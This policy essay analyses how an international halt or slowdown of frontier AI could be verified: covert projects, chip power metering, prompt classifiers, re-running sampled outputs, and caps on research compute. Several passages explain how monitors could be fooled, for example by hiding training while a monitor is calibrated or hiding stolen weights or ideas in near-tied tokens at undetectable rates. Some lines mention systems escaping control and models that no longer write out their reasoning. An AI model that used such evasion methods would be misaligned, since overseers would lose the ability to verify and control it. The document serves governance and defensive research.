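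On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has been short for some time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

The lag depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity lag might matter more to a project that wanted to steal a rival's models or hide its own communications. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have had private models at these levels before they released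 anything. A covert project could therefore be more than three months behind the true frontier, but it would still start with a very capable system without having to train it.

The newsletter Interconnects described Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, as competing with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models even though Moonshot had far fewer resources. This is good evidence that a developer can catch up with far fewer resources than the leaders. It is weaker evidence about overtaking them, because a covert project at the frontier cannot see what has worked for others, as a company in Moonshot's position can.

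An agreement can stop companies from releasing better open models, but it can't recall copies that people already have. A hidden project could improve one of these copies with reinforcement learning or other post-training. The MIRI draft bans large amounts of such training, but inspectors couldn't enforce the ban on a project they didn't know about.

A state could also steal a better model than any it could download, which would let its covert project skip the final training run, the step that needs the most compute. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) lists model parameter theft and distillation as open problems for the AI Futures Project's plan. In the plan's scenario, the participating countries resume building more capable models in January 2030, after they become confident that they can prevent theft. Larsen says the exact date isn't essential, but that they need to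 agree on this eventually.

### Why Plan A expects slow progress

The AI Futures Project's scenario has a branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the world has some 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The covert project does not reach superintelligence until about 2044. Readers found this surprisingly late, because the pause starts in 2030, when the companies are perhaps a year from superintelligence. They asked why a competent state would need more than ten years to finish the remaining work.

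The main reason is compute. Larsen's best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the research compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. A project with 500,000 chips has a 200th of the roughly 100 million that the open world uses for research. If each tenfold cut slows progress by the same factor, the project would be about 60 times slower:

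6^(log₁₀ 200) = 6^2.3 ≈ 62

The interval becomes 18 to 120. Even at the low end, one year of work would take 18 years, longer than the scenario's forecast. The comparison is rough, because Larsen's estimate is for a single tenfold cut and most of its uncertainty comes from the unknown rate of software progress. But it suggests that the scenario allows for a lot of outside help.

Much of that help would come from published research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make all AI research public, so that countries can see what is happening and companies don't race in secret. A covert project could read this research too. It would learn about nearly every new architecture and training method soon after the companies did, and could save its own chips for whatever the companies weren't allowed to try.

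Plan A tries to limit how much this is worth. Regulators slow down algorithmic research and steer companies towards improving their models with more training compute, which a covert project can't copy. They also favour algorithmic advances that are hard to transfer. For example, an innovation that helps only in enormous training runs is little use to a project with 1/200th of the compute, and a huge library of reinforcement learning tasks is harder to reproduce than an equation in a paper.

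This seems a sensible way to handle gradual progress, but it offers little protection against a fundamentally more efficient learning method. According to the scenario, any covert project would have such a method as soon as a company discovered and published it, and regulators couldn't withdraw it. One reader of the scenario thought such a discovery unlikely because so much past progress depended on scale. But the Transformer, which is the largest part of that evidence, took very little compute to discover.

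Larsen reports that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and are still substantially uncertain about the forecast. But they think inspectors would very likely discover a project of this size well before it succeeded.

### Why MIRI worries about smaller projects

MIRI agrees that large projects are hard to hide, and uses this to answer the objection that countries would cheat. Its draft agreement would be less effective against small projects. Scher calls a group of eight H100s effectively undetectable because no known method could reliably find every such group. Yet eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations Barnett studied.

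Plan A's method of estimating delays implies that small projects are almost harmless. A project with 1,000 chips has a 100,000th of the scenario's open research compute, which amounts to five tenfold cuts. Under this method each cut makes research six times slower, so the project's research would be almost 8,000 times slower. Barnett's data suggest that small projects could achieve more than this, since groups with a few chips produced a large share of the innovations that frontier models use.

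Barnett's and Larsen's figures can be partly reconciled. Many small groups worked in parallel on those innovations and read one another's papers, and Barnett's totals omit their failures, so a single small project would find far fewer innovations than the whole field did. But Larsen's factor describes one tenfold cut in chips for a well-equipped developer, and it isn't reliable across five such cuts. It is therefore very uncertain how much progress a few hundred skilled people or automated researchers could make on 1,000 chips, and this may be the most important unmeasured quantity for a halt lasting decades.

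Whether open development continues matters just as much. Under Plan A, the covert project has to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing. Under the MIRI draft, the frontier stops advancing, so the project can overtake it even with slow progress, given enough time. Software that improved by 1.5× a year would be 100 times more efficient after about 11 years. A project with 1,000 chips could then do what would have taken 100,000 at the start.

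A hidden project would also get less outside help during a halt. Companies would no longer publish frontier research or train better models for it to steal or distil, and most researchers would leave the field if their work became illegal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The project would have to make most of its own discoveries, so even 1.5× a year could be too high an estimate of progress for a small one.

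Plan A and MIRI's approach also differ in what a covert project could do with its lead. If the world had followed Plan A, a system that escaped control or served a hostile government could try to take over vast data centres and a large robot industry. After the long halt in MIRI's approach, there would be much less to take over, and the system's owners would have to build factories and data centres that satellites could see. MIRI's approach gives a covert project a better chance of getting ahead, but might leave it with fewer ways to exploit its lead quickly.

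Either approach works better if the agreement starts early. Plan A's scenario begins about a year before AI systems can fully automate coding, so a covert project has to develop its own automated researchers with limited compute. If the agreement started after a company had released a system that could do AI research by itself, the project might be able to download an open-weight equivalent. Open-weight models currently lag the first release of a capability by three to six months.

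## Monitoring inference as well as training

A project that starts with a research-capable model can make progress without training a new one, by running the model to propose improvements, write code and analyse results. A limit on training restricts only experiments large enough to count as training runs.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a few chips can run it. Training must process trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) within months. A running copy needs only enough memory to hold the parameters and enough speed to produce text at a useful rate. Inspectors could therefore find every large data centre and still miss most of the places where a finished model could run.

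### How much research a small cluster could do

According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens of text a month, or 160 million per chip. As a rough estimate, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft exempts, would process about 2.6 billion tokens a month at that rate, or 1,000 a second.

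The number of researchers this could replace depends on how many tokens a day of research takes. The table assumes 21 working days a month and a model that can do a researcher's job. Its token counts include the text the model reads as well as the text it writes.

| Tokens per workday of research | Full-time researchers from 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 120 |
| 10 million | 12 |
| 100 million | 1 |

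An estimate based on the Google figures could be too low or too high. Google also used its chips for training and many other services, so chips that handled only text could process more. But much of the text Google processed was probably input, which takes less compute to process than output, and Google's typical model was probably smaller than one that could do research. The cluster would also have no chips left for experiments.

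One cluster's dozen researchers can't replace a leading AI company, but 100 such clusters would supply 1,200, and each cluster gets more productive as software improves. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that software was cutting the price of a given level of performance by about 3× a year. If that continued, the cluster in the middle row could run about 110 researchers instead of 12 after two years, on the same chips.

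Longer reasoning can also raise a model's abilities without any new training. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and can often solve harder problems with more time. Users can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. None of this computation counts towards a training limit, and a model that inspectors tested with a small reasoning budget might be dangerous with a large one. A small cluster limits how much reasoning is possible. If each research task took ten times as many tokens, the cluster would do the work of about one researcher instead of 12. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of reasoning might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

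### Metering the chips

The least intrusive check measures how hard the chips are working and what kind of work they are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside an AI chip to sense the current supplied to it. The operator declares the chip's work, and the monitor records the current while the chip does it. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current no longer matches the recording, so inspectors don't need examples of banned work.

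From 23.4 hours of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which a chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At a site with 10,000 chips, each with a monitor that had this error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine evidence from many chips or over longer periods.

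The initial recording is the monitor's weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of declared idle time, so an honest operator would notice the mistake. But if an operator secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could later accept hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

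Inspectors could also re-run some of the declared requests to measure how much chip time or memory they take, then compare the estimated total for all declared requests with what the chips could have done. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that declared work should account for more than 95 percent of the computation, because a country might have about 5 percent of its computing power in secret data centres anyway, and hiding less than that on declared servers would add little. This standard is hard to meet by counting operations, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory.

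Metering reveals very little about customers or trade secrets, which should make it easier for companies and governments to accept. Because it reveals so little, it also can't detect research. A model probably draws about as much power when designing a training algorithm as when writing a recipe. Company-wide accounts of compute use would also miss research if they recorded only totals.

### Reading prompts and outputs

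To find out what a model is working on, inspectors need access to the content of its inputs and outputs. In Scher's proposal, automated classifiers would check every prompt, tool call and output, and flag possible restricted research. AI companies already use classifiers to catch other prohibited uses, such as attempts to get help with weapons. Scher expects it to be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers cover all of a company's traffic.

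AI research is also hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. A request to explain why a program uses too much memory could come from someone building a computer game or someone developing a better training method. Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms, because restricted research would be rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is restricted research, and that the classifier catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Reviewing whole projects instead of single requests would probably help, but users could disguise their work or divide it among several accounts.

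Classifiers also have less visible reasoning to analyze than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Content checks are far more intrusive than meters because prompts contain medical questions, legal advice and companies' unpublished code. Few governments would let a rival read them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes keeping the text with the data centre's owner and sending inspectors only signed hashes of the records. The owner would then open a random sample of those records in a secure environment, which would give inspectors only an answer in an agreed format. A classifier's answer could be just "restricted" or "not restricted".

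This would protect most of the content if both sides trusted the secure environment. It would involve reading only a sample, so it would be better at catching a large research programme than a single important conversation.

### Allowing only approved models

Inspectors could avoid reading prompts if the chips ran only models that can't do AI research. Scher considers a list of approved models, a list of banned ones and a limit on model size, and prefers the approved list because dangerous abilities are hard to rule out.

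This difficulty also makes it hard to decide which models to approve. Developers can filter research material out of the training data, try to remove the knowledge afterwards, or train the model to refuse research tasks, and then test the result. Scher warns that none of these methods is robust yet. Approval would also have to cover how people use the model, because longer reasoning or better tools could make it more capable than it was when inspectors tested it.

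Monitoring inference requires proof of which model the chips are running. One way to provide it is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the software inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as a near-term option and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. But the main cloud services don't yet offer it for inference. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer it to customers who use their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such feature.

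A signed statement would identify the model but reveal nothing about its users. However, a state might not trust signatures from hardware designed by a rival's companies. Scher points out that digital rights management, which uses similar checks to stop people copying films and software, has a poor record.

### Re-running a sample of the outputs

Inspectors can also check a declaration by repeating the calculation. The owner declares that a particular model produced an output from a given prompt, and a separate computer re-runs the model on that prompt to check. Language models choose their words partly at random, so simply comparing the two outputs doesn't work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having both computers use the same random numbers.

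At each step, the model gives every possible next token i a score, ℓ_i. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

ℓ_i + T × g_i

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the software adds. The random number g_i comes from a seed, a starting number that makes the sequence of random numbers reproducible. An inspector who knows the seed can calculate which token the declared model should have picked. If the owner's output contains a different token, the inspector measures how far that token's value falls below the highest value.

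Even when their operators are honest, two computers running the same model on the same input don't always produce identical output. Chips round numbers as they add them up, so adding them in a different order changes the result slightly and can reverse a very close choice between two tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens still matched.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the method could tell a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a change of 0.1 in sampling temperature when honest operators used different kinds of chip. Swapping in a different model should be much easier to detect than compression, so the method looks well suited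 to enforcing an approved list of models.

This check also takes little compute. The inspector already has the whole output, so the model can process all of it in parallel, which is three to five times faster than generating it one token at a time. Inspectors also need to check only a small sample. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If 1 percent of these were fraudulent, a random sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02 percent of the total, would contain about 1,000 fraudulent ones.

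### Information hidden in honest-looking text

Computers can produce slightly different outputs even when their operators run the same model honestly, so a dishonest operator could hide data in these differences. The operator could encode the data in ordinary answers by choosing between tokens that are almost equally likely, for example to smuggle out a model's parameters or the results of banned research. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that re-running outputs would limit the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for a model with 30 billion parameters. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

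Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) later tested the earlier alarm rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They found that 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed between honest runs of four models. When they raised an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous, they got false alarms in at least 98 percent of honest streams of 250 answers. The rule also missed the simpler of two attacks entirely.

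Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own method combines weak evidence from many answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by a number above 1 after a suspicious answer and below 1 after a normal one, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. They prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs, as long as honest traffic still resembles the sample used to set it up. The monitor caught the simpler attack every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms.

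An attacker who knew the seed did better. On one of the models, the monitor never detected an attack that hid 0.03 bits in each token. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, more than half of what Google processed in a month. But a one-page description of a new algorithm, around 16,000 bits, would take about 530,000 tokens. Re-running outputs is therefore a good defence against the theft of large models, but it does little to stop leaks of ideas.

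The method also can't show whether the declared work was allowed. A banned research session passes the test if the owner honestly reports the model, the prompt and the answer. To catch it, inspectors would need to combine re-running with an approved list or a content classifier. Cankaya and colleagues also leave deciding which work to permit and finding undeclared chips outside the scope of their network-tap system.

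### What Plan A has yet to settle

Plan A relies heavily on re-running outputs, and several questions about its version were still open in 2026, including who should own the computers used for re-running. If the inspectors own them, they can see exactly which program runs, but they also handle the other side's models and its customers' data. A strict limit on outgoing data would help. At 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years to leak, but a one-page algorithm would take only 16 seconds.

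These secrets are safer if the data centre's owner keeps the computers, but inspectors then can't read the program and have to recognise training from the outside. They might do this by limiting the size of each input and calculation. An ordinary request contains a few megabytes at most, while each step of training a frontier model starts from many terabytes of stored data.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a model's owner can prove that a declared model produced an output without revealing the model's parameters. Such proofs have been too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 41 days for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer methods are faster. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation into pieces and proves only a sample of them, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. But the proof covers a standardised repeat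 of the calculation, and isn't evidence that the original run took place. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes. These proofs rely on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal calculations, so they give less assurance than a full mathematical guarantee.

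It is also unclear how much hidden data inspectors could tolerate. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, so a developer might use declared servers for much of the work of training a new model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that inspectors would need at least one of three measures to slow training substantially:

- Declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation or memory.
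- Inspectors erase the servers' memory every few minutes.
- Hidden data makes up less than 0.01 percent of the output.

According to the original analysis, no known prototype met any of these standards. It estimated the hidden share in existing prototypes at about 1 percent, which is 100 times too high. A later note gave a more optimistic assessment of accounting for memory and re-running outputs, and predicted prototypes within months.

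Erasing memory looks harder. In an early test by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, a verifiable wipe of one rack of servers took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes uncleared. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, which is still too slow.

Two tests should soon provide better evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running the other test, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures.

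### Small clusters and surviving copies

These checks work only on chips that inspectors can reach. If research needs only a few chips, classifiers in the large data centres give little assurance unless nearly every smaller cluster has them too. The exemption for 16 H100s would have to end, because a model the size of Amazon's Ergo barely fits on 16 and, at 4 bits per parameter, would fit on eight. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters that Scher considers effectively undetectable, as well as any larger ones that a state had hidden.

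Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Tamper-proof logs could record the copies made during training, but as *The Closing Window* explains, someone might still reconstruct the parameters from physical signals emitted by the hardware. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

Barnett recommends that creating a dangerous model should at least trigger inference monitoring at the developer and continued surveillance for leaks. These measures could still come too late if a copy had already leaked. If only a small group had received the model, authorities might be able to stop it spreading further, though they would struggle to prove that they had. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model that can run on an unmonitored cluster, it may be effectively impossible to stop them from using it.

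### The case for stopping earlier

These problems are the main argument for halting development before models can do AI research. Until then, a violator needs skilled people as well as chips, and inspectors can concentrate on the large clusters used for training. Afterwards, as Scher notes, a violator needs only chips and a copy of the model. Inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could run it for as long as the agreement lasted. Barnett concludes that never training such a model would be far less burdensome.

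The argument is strong but hard to act on. Nobody can identify in advance which training run will produce a model capable of AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. But testers can't yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and limiting code would make new models less useful for ordinary programming. Governments would also have to give up a valuable technology before its dangers were obvious.

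Barnett's plan, published in June 2026, leaves inference on existing models unrestricted on the assumption that they aren't dangerous enough to need monitoring. OpenAI's agents can't yet fully automate research, but they already do enough of it that an agreement signed in the next year or two would probably have to monitor inference on the best models from the start.

If research-capable models already exist, governments can still try to keep the parameters secret and prevent open releases, although Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. They can also put classifiers and approved lists in all the data centres they know about, which would deny a violator the largest supply of automated researchers. Limits on large training runs would remain useful because many discoveries help only at large scale.

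*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the stricter forms of inference checking could probably delay training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. That estimate doesn't hold if AI systems are already speeding up research, since they might find ways to train models within the limits.

*The Closing Window* suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This is much easier to verify than the content of a running workload, but it would also shut down harmless services that use the same chips, and it would do nothing about chips that inspectors hadn't found.

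## Auditing how AI companies divide their compute

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, which had published Plan A the same month, responded with proposals that the United States could adopt alone. The most concrete one, from November, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into improving AI.

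This would also cover small experiments and automated researchers, which a limit on training runs misses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) combines the cap with verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it uses its chips and an independent auditor checks the report. Companies could start voluntarily, so that competitors could trust a company that said it was slowing down. A government could make the cap compulsory later.

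### What a company would report

Each company would log every job on its chips in a database, with the chip-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the entry would also identify the owner, the code, the data, any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. For inference, the entry would include the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training. The company would also log the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping data.

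The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into classes. Larsen and Dean give example disclosures from before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
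| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together are the company's capabilities compute, which falls from 66 percent to 20 percent.

The starting point is realistic for some companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on Anthropic's registration statement, a document companies file before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. The paper also cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

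On the proposal's website, Larsen and Dean suggest a public report every two weeks. It would include an error estimate and describe perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 percent of the compute classified this way went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 percent of the time. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

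Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry penalties. Companies could first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later in their financial reports. Executives who are liable for the numbers would have a reason to check them.

### Where capabilities research begins

Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute broadly, as compute that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the compute outside the category to improve capabilities much.

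That condition is hard to meet. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. The broad definition puts this work under the cap, where it competes for chips with research that only raises capabilities. A narrower definition would protect it, but would also give companies an incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety research.

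Gan's model suggests that this overlap is worth measuring. In the model, a regulator has to fix the compute shares before knowing how safety research works. In the worst case, this uncertainty adds 5.9 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Learning whether safety work also advances capabilities removes that added risk, while learning whether safety research is productive doesn't reduce it. The probabilities come from an assumed scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures.

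An earlier proposal avoided the problem by requiring publication. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave 5 percent for capabilities. A company could still use the safety compute to improve its models, but its competitors would get the results too. Auditors would mainly need to check that the company had published the work.

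Publication might lead companies to keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore begin with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the system worked. As under Plan A, a covert project could also read about any advances in capabilities in the published research.

Auditors also need to define what counts as serving customers. A company could have an outside partner do AI research through a customer account and pass back the results, or it could use another company's models. Auditors couldn't detect this from chip-hours alone, so they would need the kinds of content checks that inspectors might use for inference.

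### What auditors could miss

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. A company could rent chips that don't appear in its accounts or misclassify capabilities research. Executives might deceive the auditor, or staff might deceive the executives. Even without lying outright, a team under pressure could choose the more convenient label whenever a case is unclear. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly thinks that all limits on the inputs to AI research are fairly easy to game, though they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on.

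Larsen and Dean argue that stronger auditing could keep the error near 6 percent even under heavy pressure to cheat. If that is 6 percent of total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities could be using 21 percent. That is 1.4 times the permitted amount, but less than a third of the original 65 percent.

An error of that size seems tolerable for slowing down a large company, but it is far too big for a halt. Six percent of Google's roughly 3 million H100-equivalents would be 180,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

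The 6 percent figure is also a projection, and companies don't yet keep the accounts it requires. Anthropic plans its compute as one pool rather than by individual workload, according to Gan. In September 2026, it released a first estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of research compute between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12 percent. The safety figure relied on best-effort labels for that one week.

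Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures, which would be a useful test. In a White House accord that September, six AI and chip companies also agreed to independent audits of their safety controls, but the accord doesn't set compute shares.

### Why other restraints need the same accounts

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every way of slowing AI development needs verified accounts of how companies divide their compute. A company could break any such rule on chips that nobody is monitoring, so auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing the declared work and that the company has no others.

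Under a deployment lag, a company may use only older models for AI research. Auditors would have to check that no internal job runs a newer model, that staff aren't using one through a customer account, and that the company's compute records cover every chip. Rules that require safety measures also depend on compute records if the penalty for missing a measure is a pause in training, because someone has to use those records to verify the pause.

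The argument is strong for partial limits, which allow some research and forbid the rest, but weaker for complete bans. Lifland makes an exception for switching off the chips, and a bandwidth limit that stops large-scale training could work without anyone classifying research projects.

But Lifland also thinks delaying training runs isn't enough. If software keeps improving during the delay, the unused improvements accumulate into what Lifland calls a software overhang. Suppose a government blocks new training runs for a year while software efficiency rises tenfold. The first approved run would then have ten times as much effective compute as the same run a year earlier, and a rival might already have stolen the new methods. A cap on research compute would reduce this build-up.

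A deployment lag addresses a different part of the problem by preventing each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of nine months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long run, so they would ideally use both. Using both seems right if automated research is the main worry, since under a cap alone, better models can still get more out of the same chips.

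### How long a delay the cap could buy

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. They published the proposal only about six weeks before that start date, when the companies didn't yet have the necessary logs. They expect that even a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's international agreement.

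Gan's model gives a rough check on the estimate. It assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of research compute, that a company's total compute doubles every six months, and that an intelligence explosion would take 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of compute used for research would then add only 4.1 months, because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If total compute stayed fixed, the halving would add 7.5 months.

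The same formula gives a delay of about nine months for a cut from 65 to 15 percent, or 19 months if total compute stays fixed. A delay of a year is therefore plausible. But the square root in the formula is an assumption, and the delay depends as much on how the number of chips changes as on the cap itself.

### How quickly better software could offset the cap

Cutting the research share from 65 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 65/15, or 4.3. Better software could make up for this by letting researchers learn the same amount from fewer operations. If the efficiency of research compute grows by a factor h each year, the company regains its former research capacity after t years, where

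t = ln(4.3) / ln(h)

With an h of 10, this takes 0.64 years, or about eight months. It takes less time if the company also keeps buying chips, because a fixed share of a growing stock grows too. Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, equivalent to doubling every six months, which Gan treats as a fast case.

| Yearly gain in research efficiency | Time to offset the cut with a fixed stock of chips | Time if the stock doubles every six months |
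|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 13 months |
| 3× | 16 months | 7 months |
| 10× | 8 months | 5 months |

The cap would still delay progress after these dates. The company would have regained the research capacity it had before the cut, but without the cap it would have had about four times more.

An h of 10 is probably too high. It comes from Anson Ho's best guess of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls, but researchers at the frontier don't keep repeating experiments at last year's capability level. If they have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, each experiment may need as much compute as before. Economists disagree about compute bottlenecks because of this same uncertainty. Barnett found that the compute used for typical innovations rose about 2.5× a year, which also gives no sign that the compute needed per experiment was falling tenfold.

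The cap would also slow the software progress that is supposed to offset it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stays the same, a 4.3-fold cut in research compute slows software progress by a factor of 1.9. An efficiency gain of 10× a year would become about 3.3×, and the offset would take 15 months instead of eight. But automated researchers also run on the capped compute. If all research labour fell in proportion to compute, the gain would drop to 1.7× a year and the offset would take almost three years.

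Tadepalli also disputes METR's tentative finding that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. When Tadepalli counts this extra compute separately, AI assistance accounts for less than half of the acceleration, which makes a limit on research compute look more effective.

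These calculations leave out some things that would help the company. A smaller budget would encourage researchers to choose experiments more carefully, and better models could help them choose. Eight months is therefore a reasonable pessimistic figure for a fixed stock of chips, and one to three years is more likely if experiments do limit progress.

### Why the cap might have to tighten

Capping research at a constant percentage of compute would probably slow it most at the start. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments. In this model, the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. After the initial cut, research compute would be a fixed share of a growing stock and would grow as fast as before, so progress should eventually return to its old rate. The model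 assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so the real effect of a cap could fade sooner.

Lifland and colleagues make the related criticism that fixed shares provide most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have it late in an intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can contribute more to safety research. They suggest adjusting the shares as measured capabilities rise.

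The adjustments could quickly become large. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, a 15 percent cap has to fall to 7.5 percent after six months and 3.75 percent after a year to keep research compute constant. If research efficiency also triples every year, the cap has to fall to 1.25 percent after a year to offset both effects.

By then the cap would be smaller than the auditor's margin of error. With the doubling alone, the cap would fall below 6 percent after eight months. A company could then report 6 percent but use 12 percent, twice its allowance, and the auditor couldn't tell. Tightening the cap therefore eventually stops working unless auditing also improves.

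A cap on the amount of research compute, unlike a cap on research's share of a company's compute, wouldn't rise when the company bought more chips, but governments would still have to lower it as experiments became more efficient. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post from June 2026, proposes a hard cap on total research compute and a progressive tax below it, with a limit on individual training runs as a backstop.

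### Extending the scheme to other countries

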